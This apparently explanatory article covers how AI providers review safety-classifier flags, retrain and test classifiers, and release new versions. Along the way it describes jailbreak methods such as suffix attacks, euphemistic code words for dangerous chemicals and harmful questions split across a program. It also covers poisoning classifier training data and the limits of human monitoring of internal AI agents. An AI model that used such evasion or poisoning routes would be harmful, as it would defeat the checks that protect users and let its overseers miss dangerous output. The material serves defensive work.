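Some companies read only a tiny share of their flags. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives figures on how companies monitor the AI agents that do their internal research and engineering. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts from these agents a week. Software filters and summarises the flags, and people then read about 50, or one in 2,000, so the filter largely determines what they learn. Reading every flagged transcript at 30 minutes each would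 take nearly 1,700 full-time reviewers. These figures don't cover customers' conversations, and no company has published equivalent figures for those.

### Ways to read less

The table compares five ways of cutting the invented service's queue. The effects on the queue are assumptions, chosen to show the trade-offs.

| Method | Flags read a day | Reviewers | Type B examples a day |
|---|---|---|---|
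| Read everything | 2,813 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Raise the threshold | 1,720 | 14.3 | 1 |
| Read the half ranked most severe | 1,407 | 11.7 | 0 to 5 |
| Read two from each group of near-duplicates | 2,353 | 19.6 | 5 |
| Let a language model close clear cases | 1,590 | 13.3 | 0 to 5 |
| Read a random half | 1,407 | 11.7 | 2.5 on average |

Here the higher threshold halves the false positive rate, but it cuts recall from 90% to 80% for type A and from 5% to 1% for type B. It also removes many of the harmless conversations that are hardest for the classifier, which engineers need to reduce false flags. Reading a random half takes fewer reviewers and keeps more of type B, and engineers can correct for the missing half by counting each label twice. But about 400 harmful conversations a day go unread, and nobody investigates the accounts behind them.

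Ranking flagged conversations by severity is sensible for preventing harm, since a request for help with a nerve agent shouldn't wait behind insults. But it's a poor way to choose training examples, because a low-ranked category may get no labels for months. A provider could keep some labels coming in from every category by reserving a fifth of its reviewers' time for random draws from the rest of the queue.

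Grouping near-duplicates is a standard technique at social networks, according to *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020). It suits jailbreaks well because people copy the ones that work. The table is based on the assumption that 500 flags are copies of 20 prompts. Grouping can spread one wrong label to a whole group. For example, two conversations can share a long jailbreak template and differ only in the last line, where one user asks for malware and the other for a rude poem. Engineers also have to decide how many copies to train on. If they use all 500, the classifier may overfit to those 20 prompts, but if they use only one copy of each, the training data no longer reflects how common the attack was.

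For automatic closing, the table assumes that a model correctly closes 60% of the harmless flags and wrongly closes 3% of the harmful ones. Andersen and Maalej (2022), in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, tested a version of this on three public datasets. Their system accepted a classifier's confident answers and sent only the uncertain ones for human review. F1 scores rose from around 90% to as high as 98–99%, with up to 73.3% less human work than checking cases at random. But the experiments simulated human review by using the datasets' correct labels, so the reviewers never made a mistake.

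This method doesn't catch confident errors either. On the hate speech data, Andersen and Maalej's basic classifiers were on average 83% to 89% confident in the answers they got wrong. Type B cases that a model wrongly closes could then enter the training data as harmless. Reviewers could estimate the model's error rate by reading a random 60 of the roughly 1,220 closed cases, which would take three hours a day.

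### What a backlog does to the training data

A service that hires just enough reviewers for an average day will take a long time to catch up after a busy one. With 24 reviewers, the invented service can handle 2,880 cases a day, 67 more than arrive on an average day. If flags double for a single day, clearing the extra 2,813 takes six weeks. With 28 reviewers, it takes about five days.

The same problem can be much worse when the review team is tiny. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could read 50 a week, clearing them would take nearly two years. They accept that a company could review faster in an emergency. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but stopping the agent took another two and a half hours.

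If reviewers start with the oldest cases, a backlog delays every label. Engineers who retrain the classifier on the first of the month may then have almost no labels from the previous two weeks, when a new jailbreak would have appeared. Some delay is normal even without overload. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of a company that uses AI to conduct interviews, found a typical lag of about a week between an interview and its signed-off score. The study recorded both dates, which made it possible to distinguish when the agent changed from when anyone knew about the change.

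Starting with the newest cases gives fresher labels, but some old cases then never get read. The unread cases are rarely a random selection, which makes the gap worse for training. Reviewers with a daily target have a reason to pick short, obvious conversations and leave the 30-minute transcripts for later. Cases that need a second opinion or a specialist also take longer. When engineers retrain, the finished labels therefore come disproportionately from easy cases. A new kind of attack may be underrepresented, since its cases are likely to be both recent and difficult.

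A provider can limit this by drawing a random sample from all the flags since the last retraining and having reviewers finish every case in it, including the long ones. Reviewers can then take the rest of the queue in whatever order best protects users.

### Rare cases

People are more likely to miss something that seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in a laboratory in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that reducing the share of displays that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%.

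Professionals at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, when about 1% of scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. They knew the second session was a study, so the higher share of cancers may not explain the whole difference.

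*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Professionals didn't differ reliably from novices. The estimated average effect may be too large, because small studies found bigger effects than large ones.

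The review queue as a whole shouldn't suffer much from this, because 29% of it is harmful. But the frequency of each kind of target seems to matter, and type B makes up only 5 of the 2,813 flags, or 0.18%. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If reviewers did as badly with type B, they would correctly label one or two of the five. Reading a conversation is different from glancing at an X-ray, so the true figure could be much higher. The random samples of unflagged traffic used in audits are a harder test, since only about 0.02% of those conversations are harmful.

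Reviewers might also err in the other direction. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without being told whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include items they would previously have left out. Applying a policy is more like this sorting than like searching a picture, and reviewers seldom learn the correct answer. A reviewer who sees almost nothing harmful all day could start to label mild rudeness as harassment.

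Attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have often failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of a display they haven't looked at. In their own experiments with students, adding test cases (extra displays known to contain a target) did reduce misses. But the benefit came mainly when the test cases resembled the real targets, so test cases based on one type of target may do little for another. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found in a separate experiment that inserting test cases was no better than having two people read each scan.

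A simpler remedy is to let reviewers change their last answer. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that this option eliminated many misses. People who rarely see a target get used to answering quickly, and some notice their mistake only after pressing the button.

Test cases are useful for measurement even if they don't improve detection. Airports already use them by projecting fake weapons into screeners' X-ray images. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that AI companies plant known problems and count how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. They found no published test of this kind for the reviewers. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

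### Tired reviewers

Attention also fades over a long session. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 members of the public on a search task and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

The best evidence from a workplace comes from programmers who review code written by AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that they approved more of it over time, with less scrutiny. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points for code from GitHub's Copilot and by 3.8 for code from another agent, Devin. However, among reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 35% approved less. Some of the rise could be justified trust in better code, but reviewers also left fewer comments, which points to habit. The paper suggests rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by the same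 person.

If fatigue is strong enough, sending reviewers more cases can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 cases and then gets steadily worse. When the reviewer had to check every action an agent proposed, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When the system sent only the riskiest 64% of actions for review, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the result is a reason to study reviewer fatigue, but providers can't use it to decide how many cases to assign.

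### Help from a machine, and anchoring on it

A model can save reviewers time by showing them where to look. The risk is anchoring, in which a reviewer starts from the model's answer and adjusts too little.

*A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes Google's tests of a machine-learning tool for video moderators. The tests drew on 400 general reviewers and 150 more experienced ones who checked videos on live queues. Two general reviewers and one expert judged each video independently, and the team treated the expert's decision as correct. The first version of the tool showed a graph of the model's scores along the video's timeline. The second marked specific segments as possible violations, and the reviewer could accept or reject each one.

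| Change on ordinary traffic | Precision | Recall | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, compared with no help | +9.8% | +1.4% | 3,456 |
| Marked segments added, compared with the graph alone | +10.0% | +5.6% | 2,914 |

These are relative changes, so a precision of 50% would rise to about 55%. The graph also cut review time for videos that broke the rules, by 14% for those over 10 minutes and 20% for those over 30 minutes. The marked segments added 3% to review time, but reviewers labelled 24% more segments per video. Over three months, the extra labels helped improve the models in three policy areas by 5% to 9%, measured on labels that reviewers had made without the model's suggestions.

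Deodhar and colleagues saw little anchoring. Reviewers accepted 35% of the suggested segments, close to the 40% precision the team had set for the model, and 56% of the violations they marked didn't overlap with any suggestion. This is encouraging, but an overall acceptance rate can't show whether reviewers accepted the right suggestions. They may also have stayed alert because they expected most suggestions to be wrong. Reviewers have much more reason to stop checking a model that is right 95% of the time, and its rare mistakes are the ones they most need to catch.

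Pointing reviewers to part of a conversation is also different from showing them a verdict. For *LongRCA Bench*, a language model wrote factual summaries to help the students navigate each transcript, but gave no opinion on what had gone wrong. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), where failed transcripts averaged 73 messages, a model suggested where the error was and what type it was. People checked every suggestion and could reject it, but they were less likely to find errors the model hadn't suggested, because the suggestions were meant to spare them from reading everything. A safety team could use summaries and pointers to save time while hiding the score, and have people read a random share of transcripts without any help.

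Of the studies of rare cases, fatigue and machine help described here, only Google's study observed content moderators at work. The others involved radiologists, programmers, volunteers or simulations, and none tested people who label conversations for an AI safety classifier.

### Harm to reviewers and turnover

Reading about abuse and violence all day can make people ill. In 2023, former moderators in Kenya petitioned the country's parliament about work they had done for OpenAI through a contractor, labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. They said the work had caused them lasting psychological harm. The petition doesn't show how common such harm is among people who label AI conversations.

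*Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* lists access to counsellors, group therapy and screening of job applicants among the measures companies can take. Rotating reviewers between categories limits each person's exposure to the worst material, but they also spend less time on each policy and may apply it less consistently.

Another approach is to soften the material. *But Who Protects the Moderators?* (2018) proposed blurring disturbing images in a way that still allowed accurate decisions. For text, *HateBuffer* (2025) hid the targets of hateful comments and reworded the insults, with the original available on request. In a simulated moderation task, accuracy didn't fall. Participants described the tool as a useful buffer in interviews, but their measured mood and fatigue were no better than the control group's. They also rated the comments as less severe, which would distort any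 severity labels used in training. Rewording is also unsuitable for technical requests, because a single word may determine whether a question about a toxin is dangerous.

When reviewers leave, the labels can change even if the traffic doesn't. Suppose the share of the queue labeled harmful rises from 29% to 35% in the month a provider replaces its whole review team. Attackers may have become more active, or the new reviewers may be stricter, and the provider can't tell which from the labels alone.

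Reviewers' strictness can be compared when experienced and new staff work on the same material. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, one reviewer scored every batch of interviews, and a second joined partway through and scored about half of each later batch. The two had nine batches in common, so the study could estimate how strict the newcomer was relative to the first reviewer. For the invented service, having an experienced reviewer and a newcomer label the same 50 cases a day would add only two and a half hours of work.

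## Retraining the classifier and testing it before release

After reviewers finish labeling a batch of conversations, engineers have to combine it with the data they already have. Training the current classifier further on the new batch alone would be simplest, but neural networks trained this way tend to get worse at whatever the new data leaves out, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

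Suppose engineers at the invented service build a candidate version that catches 60% of type B attacks instead of 5%, a gain of 55 catches a day. Type A attacks are nine times as common, so if the candidate's detection rate for them fell from 90% to 84%, the service would lose 54 catches a day, leaving a net gain of one.

### What goes into the training set

Engineers usually mix older examples into every round of training so that the classifier keeps recognizing old attacks. Once a classifier reliably blocks an attack, attackers move on and the attack stops appearing in the review queue. If engineers trained only on the last six months of labels, the training set would eventually contain no examples of that attack, and the attack might start working again. They can prevent this by reserving part of the training set for each known attack type, however long ago it last appeared. A company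 that deletes flagged text after two years, as Anthropic does, may need synthetic variants to replace examples of its oldest attacks.

Deciding how many examples of a new attack to include is harder, because better detection of one attack can mean worse detection of others. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested this in *Beyond AUROC* (2026) on MTK, a jailbreak detector that compares each prompt's path through a language model with those of 1,600 stored examples, half of them malicious. They replaced 200 of the malicious examples with suffix attacks, in which the attacker adds a specially chosen string to a request. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. After each swap, they reset the threshold so that MTK would flag about 5% of harmless prompts from real users.

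| Model protected | Suffix attack caught, control | Suffix attack caught, new examples | Other attacks caught, control | Other attacks caught, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new examples completely fixed the weakness to the suffix attack but reduced detection of the 11 other attacks by six or seven percentage points. On Mistral, they didn't help with the suffix attack, and detection of the others collapsed. The missing examples can't explain this, since the control lacked them too.

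Anthropic is more optimistic and expects its classifiers to become more robust over time because, in its earlier research, training against one category of jailbreak also helped against categories that weren't in the training data. Both findings may be right, because MTK looks for prompts that are unusual compared with its stored examples, while Anthropic trains large language models on labelled text, a method that probably generalises better. Engineers can find out which effect retraining has on their classifier by testing it on every attack type after each retraining, including the types they didn't mean to change.

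### Correcting for an enriched sample

Training data from the review queue contains far more harm than ordinary traffic. This helps the classifier learn, but it also inflates the scores. If q is the harmful share of the training data and p is the prevalence in traffic, engineers can convert a score s into realistic odds of harm:

odds = s/(1 − s) × [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [q/(1 − q)]

Suppose half the training examples are harmful and the classifier gives a conversation a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 that it is harmful. If 0.1% of conversations in actual use are harmful, the odds become 9 to 999, so the chance that this one is harmful is about 0.9%.

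The conversion doesn't change the order of the scores, so engineers can skip it and choose the threshold using ordinary traffic. Uneven enrichment is harder to correct. If the training set has many harmful conversations about chemistry and few harmless ones, the classifier will score all chemistry too high, and moving a single threshold can't fix that. Engineers could weight each example by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in the audits. But then one conversation from the unflagged traffic might count 197 times, and mislabeling it could distort the classifier. Capping the weights limits the damage but brings back some of the imbalance.

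Another solution is to add harmless look-alikes to the training data, conversations that share the surface features of harmful ones. The invented service's reviewers find nearly 2,000 of these a day among the false flags, and engineers can also write them. Markov and colleagues paired insults with both demographic groups and objects to teach the classifier that neither an insult nor a group's name is hateful on its own. They found some of the phrases that misled the classifier when they removed words from a text and checked how the score changed.

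If a jailbreak uses a long role-play template, a harmless look-alike might use the same template to ask for a poem. Without such examples in its training data, the classifier may learn to flag the template itself. That does little harm if only attackers use the template, but if they copied it from a popular game, the classifier could also flag people who are just playing the game.

Markov's team found public academic datasets useful for building the first version of a classifier, but warned that the same data can make the classifier worse once a provider has enough well-labelled examples of its own.

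### Relabelling after a policy change

When a new policy allows more than the old one, reviewers need to reread only the conversations they had labelled harmful, and when it forbids more, only those they had labelled harmless. Each month, reviewers at the invented service label about 24,000 flagged conversations harmful and 60,000 harmless. At three minutes per conversation, rereading a month's worth would take them about 1,200 hours if the policy loosened and 3,000 if it tightened.

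When a policy is tightened, engineers also have to find or write new examples of what it forbids. Rereading flagged conversations isn't enough, because the old classifier had no reason to flag what the old policy allowed, so most of the newly forbidden conversations probably have no label. The test set needs relabeling too. Otherwise, a version that follows the new policy correctly will appear to have got worse.

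A classifier that reads the policy avoids some of this work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool that lets the company update its policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. This is useful because OpenAI often launches new models with stricter policies. But Safety Reasoner needs more time and computing power than an ordinary classifier, and OpenAI still had to train it on labelled examples of how to apply a policy.

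### Four ways to update a classifier

An ordinary classifier can change in several ways, and the fastest are not always the safest. The speeds here are rough:

| Change | Speed | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Minutes | Attacks that score just below the old one | Many more false flags |
| New probe | Probably under an hour of training | Cheap screening of all traffic | False flags on harmless science |
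| Fine-tuning the current classifier | Hours | A new attack with few examples | Forgetting |
| Full retraining | Hours to days | Corrected labels or a new policy | Unexpected changes in any category |

Changing the threshold requires no new labels and sometimes works surprisingly well. When Tehabsim's team used MTK to protect Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of suffix attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them when the rate was 7.6%. But in the invented service, those extra 2.2 percentage points would mean about 22,000 more false flags a day.

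Fine-tuning continues from the current classifier, while full retraining starts from the underlying language model and uses the whole dataset. Full retraining is slower, but it removes the direct effect of labels that reviewers have since corrected. Fine-tuning on the corrections may leave some of the mistakes the classifier learned from the old labels.

A probe is a tiny classifier that reads activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). It multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

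score at token t = σ(w · aₜ + b)

Here aₜ is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant and σ the function that does the conversion. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham et al. estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on one open model, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Cunningham et al. had labels only for whole exchanges, but their probe scores every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same chemistry lesson, and only one user goes on to ask about a weapon. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, even though the opening is harmless. Cunningham et al. instead averaged the probe's raw outputs over 16 tokens and gave the most weight in training to the places where this average was highest. Harmless openings in harmful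 conversations therefore had little effect on training, but a high score anywhere in a harmless conversation had a large effect.

On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it), the probe missed only about 1.4% of attacks. It almost matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe was trained on about a quarter of the available data, and adding more didn't improve it, so a larger batch of similar labels might not have helped.

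A probe also depends on the model it was built for. When the provider releases a new main model, engineers have to run the training conversations through that model and train another probe.

### Rapid response to a new jailbreak

Retraining normally needs many examples, but a provider may have seen a new jailbreak only a few times. In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed a method called rapid response, which works like this:

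1. Staff collect a few examples of the new jailbreak.
2. A language model writes many variations, for example by applying the same trick to other harmful requests.
3. Engineers train the classifier on these synthetic variants along with its existing data.
4. They test the new version and release it.

In May 2025, Anthropic reported a test of this method that used about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming programme. It split the prompts by date, generated variations on the jailbreaks in the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. The attackers' success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

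Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours. Deploying it could add days. Training is therefore a small part of the delay, especially since staff must first notice the jailbreak.

The retraining also raised the false positive rate on biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought the classifier had probably started to block general biology more often. The company suggested generating harmless advanced biology examples to correct this, but didn't report testing the idea. Few users ask graduate-level biology questions, so neither rate describes ordinary traffic.

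Splitting the prompts by date makes the test realistic in one way, because the classifier had to face attacks that came after its training data. But those attackers were working against the old classifier and had no chance to study the new one and adapt to it. Some of them had probably also contributed prompts to the earlier half, and people tend to reuse methods that work. The twentyfold improvement shows how well retraining can close a known weakness while attackers stay much the same.

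Red-team prompts are also a poor guide to production traffic. Anthropic invited 405 people to that programme and gave them target questions, whereas real attackers choose their own goals. A set containing only attacks can't be used to estimate how common an attack is, what share of flags would be correct or how many ordinary users the classifier would interrupt. Anthropic notes that its deployed classifiers are smaller than those the red-teamers faced and aim for fewer false positives, so they may be easier to beat.

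### When new labels aren't enough

Some attacks exploit limits on what a classifier can read, which retraining can't fix. Cunningham et al. describe attackers who told Claude to refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings". A classifier that read only the reply couldn't identify what the words stood for, however many examples it had trained on. Other attackers hid pieces of a harmful question throughout a computer program and had Claude put them together. Anthropic's safeguards report gives a timeframe of weeks to months for repairs that need a new design.

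Constitutional Classifiers++, published in January 2026, came from one such redesign. A probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a stronger classifier that reads the prompt and reply together. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Combining them works well because the probe's scores are less correlated with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores are with each other.

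Red-teamers attacked this system and three earlier ones. A serious weakness is an attack that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give:

| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Per 100,000 attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
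| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The newest system has the lowest rate of discovered weaknesses, but that rate is based on only one weakness. If the system were no better than the oldest one, red-teamers would still have about a 12% chance of finding one weakness or none in 198,000 attempts. The three newer systems together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate. This is firmer evidence of progress, although the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests. Experts working outside the reward programme also found jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade that worked across the target questions, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

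Anthropic trained the classifiers in these experiments on synthetic data, so the results don't measure the benefit of training on flagged conversations. Cunningham et al. suggest that data more like production traffic could improve the classifiers.

### Choosing the test sets

How engineers split data into training and test sets can make a candidate classifier look much better than it is. In the earlier example of near-duplicates, 500 flags were copies of 20 prompts. If engineers split those flags at random, nearly every prompt would have copies in both sets, and the classifier could do well in the test just by recognising prompts from its training data.

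Putting all of an account's conversations in either the training set or the test set removes much of this overlap. Cunningham et al. did something similar by testing only on exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used to train the classifiers. But people share jailbreaks, so the same prompt can still come from two accounts, and engineers should also remove near-duplicates.

Engineers can train the classifier on older data and test it on the most recent weeks to see how it would have handled what came next. For a harder test, they can remove every type B example from a trial round of training and measure how much of type B the classifier still catches. This gives a rough estimate of how well it will handle the next unknown technique. They can put the examples back before training the release version.

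A test set also becomes less reliable if engineers use it to make choices. In one experiment, Cunningham et al. combined the probe with a separate classifier and chose the weights that gave the fewest successful attacks on the test set. This makes the result look slightly better than it should, although equal weights did nearly as well.

For its May 2025 release, Anthropic checked its candidate against several kinds of test:

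| Test | Blocked |
|---|---|
| Prompts from Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack | 100% |
| Known jailbreak techniques applied to 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks from a bug bounty on an early version | 98.3% |
| VCT, a public virology test | 72.3% |
| WMDP, a public set of questions related to dangerous knowledge | 64.6% |

The last two results may not be as bad as they look, because both public sets deliberately exclude clearly hazardous material and Anthropic didn't expect or want to block everything in them. The 99.7% comes from about 10,000 prompts, all versions of the same 25 questions, so it is better evidence that the classifier handles many disguises than that it handles many subjects. The bug bounty result is the easiest to interpret because Anthropic also reported the score, 93.1%, of an earlier system that had withstood thousands of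 hours of attack.

A good overall result can also hide a weakness that affects one group of people. OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing how a model works and performs, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If the test images are representative, the classifier protects Black children less well. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the figures, because other developers' classifiers may have similar gaps that nobody outside those companies can see. A provider that retrains a classifier should compare its results for each group with the previous version's,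 because a gap between groups can widen while the average improves.

### The harmless set

To measure false flags, engineers need harmless conversations as well as attacks. Using the same set for every release makes versions comparable, but the set has to be large. On 10,000 harmless conversations, a version with a false positive rate of 0.2% would flag about 20, and one with 0.3% about 30. Chance could easily produce that difference. On 100,000, the figures would be about 200 and 300, a difference much less likely to be due to chance. If engineers draw the set from unflagged traffic, nearly all of it is harmless, so reviewers need to check only the conversations that the candidate version flags.

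The conversations also need to resemble real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for several detectors so that each would flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. At these thresholds, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model it was protecting. Other detectors had the same problem. On a second set of real users' prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5%.

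Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought the false positive rates back to about 5%, but the detectors then missed many more attacks. On Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate across 12 attack types fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. An engineer who tested only on curated prompts would have underestimated both false positives and missed attacks.

Cunningham et al. set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with real users. In production, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. These rates also missed the target, but on the low side and by much less than with the Dolly thresholds.

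A 5% false-flag rate is still far too high for a large service. When Tehabsim's team lowered the limit to 1%, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although some had an AUC above 0.95. A detector can have a high AUC because it ranks most attacks above most harmless prompts, yet still miss many attacks when the threshold is strict. In the invented service, only about 4% of the best detector's flags would be correct.

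These detectors protected small, fairly old models, so the detection rates are weak evidence about the best current systems. The attackers also did not try to adapt to the detectors, and the results would probably have been worse if they had.

A fixed test set slowly becomes outdated as people find new uses for AI. Engineers can keep it for comparisons and add a fresh random sample of traffic for each release.

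### Why precision changes online

Offline tests use stored examples, while online tests use live traffic. The same classifier can have very different precision in the two, even if its recall and false positive rate don't change. If r is recall, f the false positive rate and p the prevalence of harm, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The invented service's current classifier, whose precision is 29% on live traffic, would score 99.8% on an offline test set that is half harmful.

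OpenAI's model card for the image classifier reports offline and online evaluations separately and includes a section on interpreting online precision. In the main online result, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags would make precision about 1.9 times as high, which agrees with OpenAI's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse.

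Among companies that tried the classifier early, reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, while invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Abuse material may be more common at one company than the other, but the two figures also measure different things. The fal figure covers only high-confidence flags, and a company may have reasons not to ban someone after a correct flag. Another company that adopts the classifier should measure precision on its own traffic instead of relying on either figure.

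OpenAI's comparison doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed. Estimating that would take an audit sample.

### Running the candidate in the background

In a shadow run, the candidate scores live traffic but doesn't block anything or change what users see. The 0.05% refusal rate for Constitutional Classifiers++ comes from a shadow run between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. Cunningham et al. don't say what share of those refusals would have been correct.

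Reviewers can find out which version is better by reading a sample of the conversations on which the candidate and the current version disagree. Conversations that both versions flag don't help with this comparison. In the invented service, the candidate flags 1,054 more conversations a day, of which 55 are harmful, so a random sample of 200 would contain about ten harmful ones. Reviewers should also read any conversations that only the current version flags, because they could reveal forgetting.

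A shadow run can't show how people will react to the candidate classifier, because its decisions don't take effect. Attackers have no reason to change their methods in response, and users have no new refusals to complain about.

### Deciding whether to release

Suppose the tests confirm that the candidate catches 60% of type B and has forgotten nothing about type A, but that its false positive rate has risen from 0.2% to 0.3%:

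| Per day | Current version | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Type A caught | 810 | 810 |
| Type B caught | 5 | 60 |
| False flags | 1,998 | 2,997 |
| Recall | 81.5% | 87.0% |
| Precision | 29.0% | 22.5% |
| Reviewers needed at three minutes a flag | 23.4 | 32.2 |

The candidate makes 55 more correct flags and 999 more false ones, or about 18 false flags for each correct one. Its overall precision of 22.5% makes this tradeoff look better than it is, because only 5% of the additional flags are correct.

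The figure of 18 false flags per catch is uncertain. If engineers measured the 60% rate on 50 type B examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%, which would mean between 15 and 24 false flags per catch.

Whether this many false flags is acceptable depends on what type B does. If it extracts working instructions for a nerve agent, interrupting 18 harmless conversations to stop one attack is easy to justify. If it produces crude insults, most providers would probably not accept that many interruptions. The effect of a flag also matters, since a silent review takes the company three minutes, while a block may stop somebody's work.

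The provider should also consider next month's traffic. If every attacker switched to type B, the candidate would catch 600 attacks a day and the current version only 50. The candidate would then add fewer than two false flags for each extra attack it caught. Waiting until type B is common would make the decision easier, but many attacks would succeed in the meantime.

Engineers may also be able to reduce the candidate's extra false flags before releasing it. They could raise its threshold until its false positive rate returned to 0.2%. If it then caught 88% of type A and 40% of type B, it would still find 17 more harmful conversations a day than the current version, with no extra false flags. Or they could send the 1,054 additional flags to a stronger classifier. If that classifier kept 90% of the harmful conversations and dismissed 80% of the rest, the service would catch about 50 more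 harmful conversations and add 200 false flags, or about four for each additional catch.

### Staged release and rollback

A provider that decides to release the new version can start with a small share of accounts. Assigning versions by account is better than assigning them by conversation, because otherwise an attacker could resend a prompt until it reached the weaker version.

With 1% of the traffic, the new version would handle about 10,000 conversations a day. It should produce about 30 false flags a day, compared with 20 under the old one, so an unexpected jump to 100 would be obvious within a day. But the same traffic would contain only about one type B attack a day, so a small release would show engineers almost nothing about whether the new version catches the attack it was built to stop. For that, they have to rely on the earlier tests and on new attempts by red-teamers.

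Before the release, staff should write down what would make them reverse it, such as a certain number of confirmed false blocks. They also need to keep the old classifier and its threshold ready to use, because the same score can mean something different in the new version. Returning to the old version also restores its weaknesses, so if attackers are already using type B, the provider could keep the new classifier running in the background and send its type B flags to reviewers while engineers fix the false positives.

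## Guarding the training data against deliberately submitted prompts

A retrained classifier can also get worse when someone poisons its training data by submitting prompts or reports meant to corrupt it. Anyone with an account can write a prompt that the classifier flags, and if a reviewer confirms the flag, the prompt may become a training example. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, noted that when a system trains on user data, an attacker can inject malicious examples just by creating an account.

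### Aims and channels

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes attacks that change a system's training from those that exploit weaknesses it already has. Poisoning belongs to the first group because it creates a new weakness, and ordinary jailbreaks belong to the second. The paper also separates attacks that make a filter miss harmful material from those that make it block harmless material, and broad attacks from those aimed at a particular message.

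Someone may want a classifier to block harmless requests as well as miss harmful ones. A business might want a rival's customers to get refusals, or an activist might want to put a subject off limits. Enough false flags may also lead the provider to raise the threshold for flagging, which will let more real attacks through.

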